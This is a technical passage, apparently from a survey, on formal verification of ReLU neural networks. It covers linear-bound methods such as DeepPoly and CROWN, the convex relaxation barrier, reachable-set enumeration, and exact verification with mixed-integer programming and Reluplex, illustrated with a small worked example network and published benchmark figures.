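The upper line joins the end points of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph never rises above it between them. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Any such line is a valid lower bound, because it lies at or below 0 for negative z and at or below z for positive z. DeepPoly uses a slope of 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. The area is 0.5·u(u − l) for slope 0 and 0.5·(−l)(u − l) for slope 1, so DeepPoly uses slope 1 when u > −l.

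To bound an output, the verifier starts with its formula and replaces each neuron by a linear bound, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. This is back-substitution. For an upper bound, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its lower line. For a lower bound, the choices are reversed. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so each upper line is z/2 + 1:

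1. y = a1 + a2.
2. y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1).
3. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, this is y ≤ x1 + 2.
4. Since x1 is at most 1, y ≤ 3.

With slope 0, the lower bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. Singh and colleagues use the same two neurons as the first hidden layer of the network that explains DeepPoly, and they report the same improvement from 4 to 3. Carrying the formula back to the inputs gives a tighter bound than plugging in the ranges of a1 and a2 at step 1 because the x2 terms cancel in step 3.

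The same reasoning applies to the property itself. A classifier picks the label with the highest output, so the verifier has to show that one output always exceeds another. In the full network of Singh and colleagues, the computed ranges of the two outputs are 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, which overlap and so don't prove the property. Back-substituting the difference between the outputs instead gives a lower bound of 1, which does prove it.

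A ReLU with input z has two natural lower bounds, 0 and z. DeepPoly keeps only one because keeping both would give a sum of p neurons with positive coefficients 2^p possible lower bounds after one substitution, which would reintroduce path explosion.

Bounding each activation function with one line above and one below keeps the amount of computation moderate. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) give a running time quadratic in the number of layers, because finding each neuron's range requires a separate substitution back to the input. The computation needs no general-purpose solver and consists of matrix operations that run well on graphics processors.

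### The triangle as a merge of two phases

The graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two segments. In the inactive phase, the point (z, a) moves along the horizontal segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0). In the active phase, it moves along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both segments is the triangle with these three corners, and three inequalities describe it:

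a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues prove more generally that the convex hull of any bounded activation function's graph is the region between its greatest convex lower bound and its smallest concave upper bound.

In the terms used for programs, the triangle is a lossy merge of two paths. An exact merge would record a = ite(z > 0, z, 0), which contains a disjunction. The triangle instead allows every weighted average of an inactive point and an active point. For the example neurons, it allows z = 1, a = 1.5, which is one quarter of (−2, 0) plus three quarters of (2, 2). No real execution produces this point, because a = 1 when z = 1. However, the merged problem has only linear inequalities, so a linear programming (LP) solver can handle it efficiently.

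All the methods so far enclose the same two segments in different shapes. For a neuron with range −2 to 2, they compare as follows:

| Method | Shape around one ReLU | Area | Resulting range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Rectangle | 8 | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | Parallelogram | 4 | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly, CROWN) | Region between one upper and one lower line | 4 | 0 to 3 |
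| Triangle relaxation | Convex hull of the graph | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Exact | The two segments | 0 | 0 to 2 |

The triangle has half the area of the DeepPoly shape but doesn't improve the range of y, because the upper bound depends only on the upper line, which is the same in both methods.

The remaining error of 1 comes from the triangle relaxation. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both sums are 1, so the real network computes a1 = a2 = 1 and y = 2. The triangle lets each neuron go up to 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, so y can reach 3, and each ReLU contributes half of the error. The relaxation also reaches 3 at other values of x2, because the bound x1 + 2 doesn't depend on x2. At x1 = x2 = 1, the first neuron is exact (a1 = 2), but the second has z2 = 0 and may take the value 1 instead of 0, so the whole error comes from the second neuron.

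### Tuning the lower slopes

DeepPoly picks slope 0 or 1 to minimise the area of the relaxation, without considering the property being verified. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead optimise the slopes in *Fast and Complete*. Their method is now known as α-CROWN and is the source of the α in α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. A poor choice of slope loosens the bound, but every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid one, so the verifier can adjust all the slopes by gradient steps, recompute the bound and stop at any point.

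The example network shows the benefit if the property is y ≥ x1, which is true for every input. With lower slopes α1 and α2 for the two neurons, back-substitution gives

y − x1 ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2.

If both slopes are 0, the right side is −x1, which can be as low as −1. The other three combinations of 0 and 1 also give a minimum of −1. With both slopes at 0.5, the right side is exactly 0, which proves the property.

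Tuning doesn't help with the original property, y ≤ 2.5. Both neurons have positive weights in y, so the upper bound uses only their upper lines, and the ranges of z1 and z2 determine those lines. In deeper networks, lower slopes also affect upper bounds, through negative weights and the ranges of later neurons.

Xu and colleagues point out that, for fixed neuron ranges, the best slopes give the same bound as an LP solver on the triangle relaxation. α-CROWN can do better than the usual LP setup, which computes the ranges once with a fast method and then keeps them fixed, because it can tune the slopes behind those ranges together with the final bound. It still relies on the triangle relaxation, so it can't beat an LP approach that also computes every intermediate range as tightly as the triangles permit.

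### Why errors grow

The triangle is least accurate at z = 0, where its upper edge has height −ul/(u − l) and the ReLU outputs 0. That height is 1 for a range from −2 to 2, but less than 0.1 for a range from −0.1 to 2. The triangle therefore adds little error when a neuron's range barely extends below zero, and much more when the range extends far on both sides of zero.

Wide ranges come from large input sets. If both inputs of the example network range from −r to r, the true maximum is 2r and the linear bound is 3r, so the error is r. DeepZ's results on a digit classifier with 34,688 hidden units show how the verified share falls as the input set grows:

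| Allowed change per pixel | Verified robustness | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |

Larger input changes are more likely to fool the network, which may explain part of this decline. The rise in running time comes from the method, because more neurons become unstable as the input set grows and each adds a noise symbol.

Depth adds to the error because the verifier computes each neuron's range from the bounds of the layers before it. Suppose the example network has another neuron, a3 = ReLU(y − 2.5). The true range of y − 2.5 is −2.5 to −0.5, so this neuron is always inactive. A verifier that has only proved y ≤ 3 computes the range −2.5 to 0.5 and treats the neuron as unstable, with an output of up to 0.5. If the next layer multiplies a3 by 10, an output that is always 0 gets an upper bound of 5. With interval bounds, the upper bound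 is 15.

Salman and colleagues list these causes and add another, that the relaxation treats a layer's neurons as if their sums could vary independently within their ranges. In the example, z1 and z2 can't both be 2, but each one's triangle covers the full range from −2 to 2.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Tighter algorithms and faster solvers can bring a verifier closer to the bound that the triangles imply, but not past it. In 2019, Salman and colleagues studied how much this limit matters in practice. They first showed that most fast verifiers of the time, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, are special cases of one scheme that relaxes each activation function separately. They also proved that the same limit applies to verifiers that solve the dual problem, in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound.

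They then computed the limit. Layer by layer, they solved two linear programs for every neuron, one for the lower end of its range and one for the upper end, and finally one for each wrong label. This takes far too much computation for everyday use. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The comparison used handwritten digits and measured robust error, the share of test images for which some permitted change leads to a wrong label. An attack that follows the network's gradient (projected gradient descent, or PGD) finds real violations and gives a lower limit. Proofs of robustness give an upper limit. The network in these rows has two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

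| Training | Change per pixel | Attack: at least | Exact solver: at most | Best triangle bound: at most | Fast bound: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With a linear relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network in the second row, the best triangle bound improves on the fast one by about 10 percentage points, and the exact solver improves on the best triangle bound by another 27. At least 27% of the images are therefore robust but impossible to verify with any triangle-based method. The true figure may be higher, because the exact solver had a one-hour limit per problem and often reached it on the first two networks.

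A separate experiment measured how much each pixel must change before the network makes a mistake. On digits, for networks trained normally or on attacked images, the change at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the change the relaxations could guarantee to be safe. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. These figures are less conclusive than the table because they come from ten images per data set, and some of the gap may exist because the attack missed smaller changes that also cause mistakes.

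The last row of the table shows that the barrier depends on the network. If training already penalises loose bounds, the triangle is nearly exact. Salman and colleagues mention that even intervals had produced state-of-the-art verified accuracy when used in training. But such training severely restricts the network and, according to Baader and colleagues, lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### What intervals and triangles cannot express

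The failures may come from the particular weights, and another network computing the same function might be easy to bound. Baader and colleagues ask which functions have at least one ReLU network with a precise analysis, meaning that the computed output range equals the true range on every input box.

Interval analysis is imprecise even for the absolute value. The simplest network for it computes |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, intervals give a range of 0 to 2, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Mirman and others that no ReLU network for |x| has a precise interval analysis. The triangle relaxation gives the true maximum for this network, since its upper bounds on the two ReLUs, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1.

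Networks that interval analysis bounds exactly can express every monotone continuous piecewise linear function of one variable with finitely many pieces. Networks that DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation bounds exactly can also express every convex one. Under the triangle relaxation, the number of suitable networks grows exponentially with the number of bends, while fixing the lower slope at 0 permits only one network of the standard form.

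The triangle relaxation gives a loose bound even for the maximum of two numbers, which a network can compute as max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the input to the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1. At x1 = x2 = 1, the triangle's upper line then allows a ReLU output of 1/2 instead of the true 0, so the computed maximum is 1.5 instead of 1.

Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network for the maximum of x1 and x2 has a precise triangle analysis. Any such network has a point on the line x1 = x2 around which every ReLU either keeps its phase or switches exactly on that line. Near this point, replacing the whole network with the natural one does not make the triangle analysis any looser. The natural network's analysis is imprecise, so the original network's analysis must be too. The result is striking because one evaluation is enough to find the function's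 largest value on a box. The maximum never decreases when an input grows, so its largest value is at the upper corner.

These theorems concern exact bounds on every box. A 2020 result that Baader and colleagues also cite shows that for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance. So interval bounds can be good enough in principle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training finds such a network.

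### Bounds that pass the barrier

The barrier applies only to relaxations that treat each ReLU as a function of its own sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it with a relaxation of single neurons that is significantly stronger than the triangle. The paper also presents a fast propagation method that outperformed the best possible triangle-based algorithm on a public set of test networks. Baader and colleagues describe the relaxation as considering several inputs of the neuron jointly.

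The example network shows why that helps. The first neuron is a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and both inputs are at most 1 and at least −1. Hence

a1 ≤ 1 + x1 and a1 ≤ 1 + x2.

The inequalities a1 ≤ 1 + x1 and a1 ≤ 1 + x2 hold whether or not the neuron is active. If it is inactive, a1 is 0 and the right sides are never negative. If it is active, a1 is x1 + x2, which is at most 1 + x1 and at most 1 + x2. Averaging the two inequalities gives a1 ≤ 1 + z1/2, the triangle's upper line, so the triangle's upper bound is weaker than the two inequalities together.

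The same argument gives a2 ≤ 1 − x2 for the second neuron. Adding this to a1 ≤ 1 + x2 gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, and proves the property with all four activation patterns still merged.

This works neatly because the example has two inputs and one hidden layer. In a larger network, a neuron with many inputs has very many such inequalities, and the verifier has to select the useful ones. According to the 2020 paper, computing the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem. Constraining several ReLUs together is another way past the barrier. It tightens the bounds further but doesn't make them exact for every network either.

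### What to do when the bound fails

If a bound is too weak to prove the property, either the network violates the property, or it satisfies the property and the relaxation is too coarse. The bound alone is not enough to determine which. The triangle relaxation is inconclusive in the example because 3 is greater than 2.5.

The next step is to search for a real violation with an attack such as PGD, which starts from an input in the permitted set and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases y. At x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.1, both neurons are active and y = 2·x1, so an attack starting there raises x1 to 1 and reaches y = 2. At x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0, both neurons are inactive and y is 0 in the whole neighbourhood, so an attack starting there finds no direction that increases y. Attacks therefore need several starting points, and a failed attack does not prove that no violation exists.

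A successful attack disproves a requirement, because anyone can run the network on the input it found and check the output. Together, the attack and the bound place the true maximum of y between 2 and 3. The requirement y ≤ 1.9 is therefore false, y ≤ 3 is proved, and y ≤ 2.5 is undecided. Salman and colleagues also found many undecided cases in their large-scale experiments. For the network trained on attacked images, the attack disproved robustness for 16% of the images and the best triangle bound proved it for 38%, which left 46% undecided.

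The relaxed problem also supplies a candidate to test. When an LP solver maximises y over the triangles, it returns values for the inputs as well as for the neurons, for example x1 = 1, x2 = 0, a1 = a2 = 1.5 and y = 3. The verifier runs the real network on these inputs:

| | Relaxed solution | Real network at the same input |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| a2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| y | 3 | 2 |

The real output satisfies y ≤ 2.5, so the solution is a spurious counterexample. If it had exceeded 2.5, the verifier would have found a violation with a single run. A spurious result rules out only this candidate, and another input might still violate the property. The difference between each neuron's relaxed and real values shows where the relaxation introduces error in this solution, which can guide the choice of which ReLU to split. That guidance depends somewhat on chance, because the solver could equally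 have returned x1 = x2 = 1, with the whole error on the second neuron.

Some spurious solutions survive any improvement to the bounds of a single layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the hidden neurons

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

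The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, and the network's true minimum output is 1. The input (−1, −1) gives the hidden values (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Every convex set that contains both of these hidden points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore can't even prove that the output is at least 0.5, however tightly it bounds each layer.

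The point (1, 1) is spurious because it would require x2 = 0 and x1 = −1.5, which is outside the permitted range for x1. To exclude the point, the verifier has to use constraints that span several layers or treat some of the merged cases separately.

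## Exact verification by enumeration or by one solver query

If the merged bound is too weak and no attack finds a violation, an exact method can still decide the property, given enough time. The verifier can enumerate the activation patterns and check each one separately, or it can merge them all without loss and give the result to a solver as one query. On the example network, both methods prove y ≤ 2.5 with at most ten small linear programs. On larger networks, enumeration time depends mainly on how many patterns the inputs can reach, while solver time depends on how many neurons the solver has to split before its bounds are tight enough.

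### Pushing a set of inputs through the network

Enumeration propagates the whole input set through the network and splits it at each unstable ReLU, as the diamond in the example network illustrated for one layer. After the last layer, it has one piece for each activation pattern that some input produces, and it checks each piece against the property.

The verifier needs to store sets in a form that makes these steps fast. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) uses polytopes, which are sets described by a finite list of linear inequalities. Cutting a polytope only adds an inequality, but applying a layer's weights to it is slow in high dimensions because this requires converting between inequalities and corner points.

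Star sets avoid this conversion. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a star by a centre c, a matrix V and a list P of linear inequalities on a vector α. The star contains every point c + Vα for which α satisfies P, and any bounded polytope has such a description. The steps then become simple:

- An affine layer Wx + b changes the centre to Wc + b and the matrix to WV. P stays the same.
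- A cut Hx ≤ g adds the inequality (HV)α ≤ g − Hc to P. The centre and the matrix stay the same.
- Setting a neuron to zero clears its entry in c and its row in V.

To find a neuron's range, the verifier solves two linear programs over P. The vector α has only as many entries as the network has inputs, so these programs have few variables even if the layers are wide. Each split adds one inequality.

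On the example network, where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The input star has its centre at the origin and the identity matrix as V, and P restricts α1 and α2 to the range from −1 to 1. So α is simply the input.
2. The first layer changes the rows of V to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which means z1 = α1 + α2 and z2 = α1 − α2.
3. Two linear programs give z1 the range −2 to 2, so the verifier splits. The active copy gains the inequality α1 + α2 ≥ 0. The inactive copy gains α1 + α2 ≤ 0, and its first row becomes (0, 0).
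4. In both copies, z2 still ranges from −2 to 2, so each copy splits again.
5. In each of the four resulting pieces, y is a linear expression in α. Four more linear programs give the maxima 2, 2, 2 and 0.

All four maxima are below 2.5, which proves the property with ten linear programs.

The pieces can also be used to answer other questions about the same inputs. Suppose the requirement were y ≤ 1.5, which is false. Adding y > 1.5 to each piece's inequalities empties one piece and leaves a polygon in each of the other three. Together, they contain every input that violates the requirement, whereas a solver query normally returns only one. Tran and colleagues did this for an aircraft network. Of the 421 stars at its output, 60 reached the forbidden region, and computing the complete set of violating inputs from them took about a second.

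### Why few inputs mean few patterns

A layer with n neurons has 2^n possible patterns, but a layer with few inputs can reach only a fraction of them. With two inputs, the points where a neuron's sum is zero form a line, and the neuron is active on one side of it. The lines of all the neurons cut the plane into regions, and each region corresponds to one pattern. The k-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most k − 1 points, which divide it into at most k segments. Each segment cuts one region in two, so the k-th line adds at most k regions. A layer with 50 neurons therefore has at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276 reachable patterns.

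With d inputs, the limit is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. For a layer of 50 neurons:

| Inputs | Reachable patterns, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 3 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 50 or more | 2^50, about 1.1 × 10^15 |

The last row shows why this limit doesn't help with images. If a layer has n neurons and at least n pixels can vary, the formula gives 2^n.

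A third neuron in the example network, with the input z3 = x1, shows how a pattern becomes unreachable. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the third neuron must be active if the first two are both active, and inactive if they are both inactive. Only six of the eight patterns remain. The conditions for the other two hold only at the origin, which the neighbouring pieces already cover. The verifier never creates these two pieces. In the piece where the first two neurons are active, it finds that z3 ranges from 0 to 1, so it doesn't split on the third neuron.

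In a deeper network, the second layer's sums are affine functions of the inputs within each region of the first layer. The same limit therefore applies within each region, and the total number of patterns is at most the product of the layers' limits. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of patterns grows polynomially with the width, but the exponent can be large.

Actual counts are much lower than these limits. Xiang and colleagues enumerated a network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven ReLUs each. Its 49 ReLUs have about 560 trillion conceivable patterns. The first layer produced 20 of the 64 pieces the formula allows, and the whole network produced 1,250. The computation took 1,238 seconds, or 705 seconds on four processor cores. The weights were random, so the result is only weak evidence about trained networks.

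The size of the input set matters too, because a larger set crosses more of the boundaries where neurons switch. In *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) varied the colour channels of a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph:

| Allowed change per channel | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42,931 | 49 s |
| 0.06 | 766,849 | 766 s |
| 0.10 | 2,722,864 | 2,930 s |

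The method stores the corners and faces of each piece, so it can check which side of a boundary the corners lie on without solving a linear program. It processed roughly a thousand pieces per second. A faster variant splits only at the neurons with the most influence on the output and keeps just one of the two parts at the others. With 1% of the neurons selected, it produced 143 pieces in 5 seconds at the largest change. This variant can find violations but can't prove that there are none, because it discards real behaviours.

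### Making enumeration faster

In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) looked for faster ways to process the same patterns as star-set enumeration. They tested their tool, nnenum, on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Checking four properties on every network gives 180 problems, some with violations and some without.

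The first change replaced layer-by-layer search, which processes all the pieces of one layer before moving to the next, with depth-first search, which follows one piece to the output before returning to the others. Depth-first search takes about as long if the property holds, but often finds a violation much earlier. On one violated property, it took 0.7 seconds, while the layer-by-layer search hadn't finished after ten minutes. Depth-first search also keeps fewer unfinished pieces in memory.

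Most of the other changes reduce the number of linear programs needed to decide whether a neuron can switch:

- nnenum computes the neuron's smallest and largest values instead of making two copies of the set and testing whether each is empty.
- With every piece, it carries one concrete point. If the neuron is positive at that point, only the smallest value is in question, so one linear program is enough. In the example, the input (0.5, 0.2) gives z1 = 0.7. One program then finds the minimum of −2, and nnenum can split without computing the maximum.
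- It also carries a zonotope that encloses the piece. If the zonotope shows that the neuron can't switch, no linear program is necessary.
- It computes the ranges for a whole layer before splitting. A neuron that is stable in a piece is also stable in every part of that piece, so nnenum doesn't have to check it again.
- After a split, it shrinks the box from which it generates the zonotope, so that the zonotope fits the smaller piece better.

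The example with three neurons shows a limit of the last step. In the piece with α1 + α2 ≥ 0 and α1 − α2 ≥ 0, the third neuron's input α1 can't be negative. But neither inequality alone narrows α1's range of [−1, 1], so a method that uses one inequality at a time still allows α1 = −1. Solving linear programs over both inequalities narrows the range to [0, 1]. Bak and colleagues tried both methods and found that using one inequality at a time was faster overall, though less precise.

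The table gives the times in seconds for three of the 180 problems. Each row's method adds to or replaces part of the method in the row above. The time limit was 600 seconds.

| Version | Property 3, network 1-1 (holds) | Property 1, network 1-1 (holds) | Property 2, network 2-6 (violated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 561 | over 600 | over 600 |
| Depth first | 526 | over 600 | 284 |
| Smallest and largest values | 232 | 399 | 146 |
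| Concrete point | 116 | 166 | 58 |
| Zonotope as well | 80 | 159 | 65 |
| Ranges for the whole layer | 58 | 129 | 48 |
| Shrinking the box | 58 | 50 | 18 |
| 12 threads | 12 | 10 | 8 |

With all these changes, nnenum solved each of the 180 problems in under ten minutes on a laptop. The method also runs much faster on many cores. One problem with 484,555 patterns took 655 seconds on a single thread and about 15 seconds on a server with 48 cores.

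Implementation can affect running time more than the choice of method. On a ninth property, nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV, the original star-set tool, took 12,576 seconds, although both explored 338,600 patterns. Neurify, which bounds merged cases and refines them where necessary, took 393 seconds. Comparing Neurify only with NNV would have suggested that enumeration is slower.

Enumeration is no faster when a property holds by a wide margin. Property 1 requires one output to stay below 1,500, and on network 1-1 that output is always below 1. Neurify proved this in 0.1 seconds with a coarse bound, whereas nnenum went through every pattern and took 10 seconds. In the example network, y ≤ 3.5 follows from the triangle bound of 3, but enumeration would solve the same ten linear programs as for y ≤ 2.5.

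Bak and colleagues developed and tested their improvements on the same networks, and they acknowledge that this risks overfitting. They found that nnenum succeeded on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs only for sufficiently small changes to the image. They consider enumeration the wrong approach for such networks, and nnenum later added overapproximation. Its linear programs use floating-point arithmetic, so the proofs are exact only up to rounding errors.

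### Writing the network as one query

For exact merging, mixed-integer linear programming replaces the if-then-else of each unstable ReLU with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output a, the encoding is

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), a ≤ uδ.

If δ = 1, the second and third inequalities force a = z, and a ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. If δ = 0, the first and fourth force a = 0, and a ≥ z requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The remaining inequality in each case holds because z lies between l and u. The encoding therefore allows exactly the points on the ReLU's graph.

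Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use this encoding and note that it turns into a known convex relaxation if δ may take any value between 0 and 1. That relaxation is the triangle. To see this, multiply the third inequality by u and the fourth by −l, which is positive, and add them. The terms with δ cancel, leaving

(u − l)a ≤ u(z − l),

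which is the triangle's upper line. Conversely, for any point in the triangle, δ = a/u satisfies all four inequalities. For the example neurons, with l = −2 and u = 2, the two inequalities are a ≤ z + 2(1 − δ) and a ≤ 2δ, and half their sum is a ≤ z/2 + 1.

A solver that drops the 0-or-1 requirement computes the triangle bound from the previous section. The bound's tightness depends on each neuron's range, from l to u. Some earlier verifiers replaced −l and u with the larger of the two, M. For a neuron that ranges from −0.1 to 2, M is 2, and the relaxation allows an output of 1 at z = 0. With the true range, it allows only outputs below 0.1.

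Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute the ranges in stages. They start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for the neurons it doesn't prove stable, since a stable neuron needs no δ. They also drop every wrong label whose largest possible score is below the smallest possible score of another label, because such a label can't have the highest score.

They measured the effect of these steps on a digit classifier trained to be robust, with a permitted change of 0.1 per pixel:

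| Version | Time for ranges | Time for main query | Search nodes, mean | Search nodes, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.91 | 0 |
| Linear programs for all ranges | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.91 | 0 |
| Ranges for all valid images instead of the permitted changes | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 | 65 |

The time for computing ranges in the last row excludes about an hour of preparation that the verifier does once for all images. With tight ranges, the solver hardly had to search. The main query took about 700 times as long when the ranges were computed without using the limit on how much the image may change.

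### The solver still enumerates

Even when given a single query, a mixed-integer solver uses its own branch and bound to split the problem into cases. It splits a case by fixing one δ to 0 in one subcase and to 1 in the other, and it solves a linear program for each case in the search tree.

For the example network and y ≤ 2.5, the search takes five linear programs:

| Fixed variables | Largest y in the relaxed problem | Next step |
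|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Split on δ1 |
| δ1 = 0 | 2 | Proved |
| δ1 = 1 | 3 | Split on δ2 |
| δ1 = 1, δ2 = 0 | 2 | Proved |
| δ1 = 1, δ2 = 1 | 2 | Proved |

In the relaxed solution of the first row at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both δ variables equal 0.75, so neither neuron is set to active or inactive. With the first neuron inactive, y equals a2, which is at most 2, so the solver does not need to split the second neuron in that case. It proves the property with three final cases instead of four. In a large network, one successful bound can replace checking an enormous number of patterns.

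The first linear program is enough to prove a weaker property such as y ≤ 3.5. A property that barely holds, such as y ≤ 2.01, still takes all five, but no more, because the final cases are exact. In general, the solver does less work when the property's margin and the ranges let it leave more cases merged.

### Encodings stronger than the triangle

A solver can also reduce its search by starting from a tighter relaxation. Adding constraints on a neuron's individual inputs tightens the relaxation by excluding some relaxed solutions without removing any exact ones. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) studies such encodings.

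For the first neuron of the example, a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), each upper bound comes from choosing which inputs to keep as variables and which to replace with their upper limit of 1:

| Inputs kept | Inequality |
|---|---|
| None | a1 ≤ 2·δ1 |
| x1 | a1 ≤ 1 + x1 |
| x2 | a1 ≤ 1 + x2 |
| x1 and x2 | a1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − δ1) |

The first and last rows are the two upper bounds of the ordinary encoding. The middle rows are the inequalities that proved y ≤ 2 in the previous section, so a solver that includes them for both neurons doesn't have to split.

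A neuron with d inputs has 2^d such inequalities. Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, they describe the convex hull of the neuron's behaviour over its input box. No solver can list them all for a neuron with hundreds of inputs, but it can add those that its current relaxed solution violates. Each added inequality may shorten the search but makes every linear program in it larger. Alternatively, the encoding can give every neuron its own copy of its inputs for the active phase. This describes the same hull with few inequalities, but a neuron connected to 784 pixels then needs 784 extra variables.

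Even combining the full hulls of all the neurons doesn't give the hull of the network, as the example with hidden values (2, 0) and (0, 2) showed. So the solver usually still has to split in deeper networks.

### Splitting only when repairs fail

SMT solvers can also verify networks exactly. In the simplest encoding, each ReLU becomes an explicit "or" between its two phases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that, for n ReLUs, this makes a solver split the problem into up to 2^n subproblems in practice as well as in theory. Before *Reluplex*, dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

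Reluplex postpones the splits. It builds on the simplex method, which keeps a value for every variable, lets some values violate their bounds, and repairs them one at a time while keeping all linear equations satisfied. Reluplex gives each neuron separate variables for its input z and output a, lets a differ from max(0, z) temporarily, and repairs these mismatches along with the bound violations.

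Suppose the solver looks for an input of the example network with y ≥ 1.5. Leaving out the algebra, one possible run is:

1. All variables start at 0. The equations hold, but y is too small.
2. The solver raises a1 to 1.5, which makes y = 1.5. Now z1 = 0 and a1 = 1.5 don't match.
3. It raises z1 to 1.5 by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. This changes z2 to 0.5, which doesn't match a2 = 0.
4. It raises a2 to 0.5, so y = 2. Every constraint now holds.

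The input (1, 0.5) is a real solution, and the solver found it without splitting any ReLU.

If the solver looks for y ≥ 2.5 instead, no repair can succeed, so it has to split. It guesses that a ReLU is active or inactive and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. If the first neuron is inactive, y is at most 2. If it is active, the solver also has to split the second neuron. This gives the same three final cases as the mixed-integer search.

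Katz and colleagues verified several properties of ACAS Xu networks this way. They found that they could ignore many ReLUs in the search, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more. Even so, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), Reluplex needed several hours for these networks, and more than two days in one case.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents Planet, which searches directly over the phases. Whenever it has fixed some of them, it uses a linear approximation of the whole network to infer others. In the example with three neurons, fixing the first two as active implies that z3 = x1 can't be negative, so the third must be active as well. Planet also records conflicts found during the search to avoid repeating them.

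*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that Planet's approximation, which includes the triangle relaxation for every neuron, is tighter than Reluplex's. However, Planet has no rule for choosing which neuron to decide first, and it doesn't search for a feasible point in a way that would let it stop early. So Reluplex was designed to find solutions with few splits, while Planet is better equipped to rule out cases.

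Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes its second version. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks. Late splitting doesn't always save time. On the ninth ACAS Xu property, Marabou took 15,235 seconds in the 2020 comparison and nnenum took 88. This is one measurement by the developers of nnenum, and Marabou has changed since.

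### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Given the activation pattern of a claimed violation, a single linear program can confirm that the violation exists. Checking a pattern is fast, but finding the right one may take a long time.

The other half follows from the fact that ReLUs can imitate logic. Take a formula made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. This is a standard NP-complete problem. To turn it into a network:

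- Give each logical variable an input x between 0 and 1. The sum ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) equals 0.5 only if x is 0 or 1, so requiring that output forces x to be a truth value.
- For the clause "p or q or not r", compute s = p + q + (1 − r) and the output 1 − ReLU(1 − s). This output is 1 exactly if s is at least 1, which means that at least one part of the clause is true.

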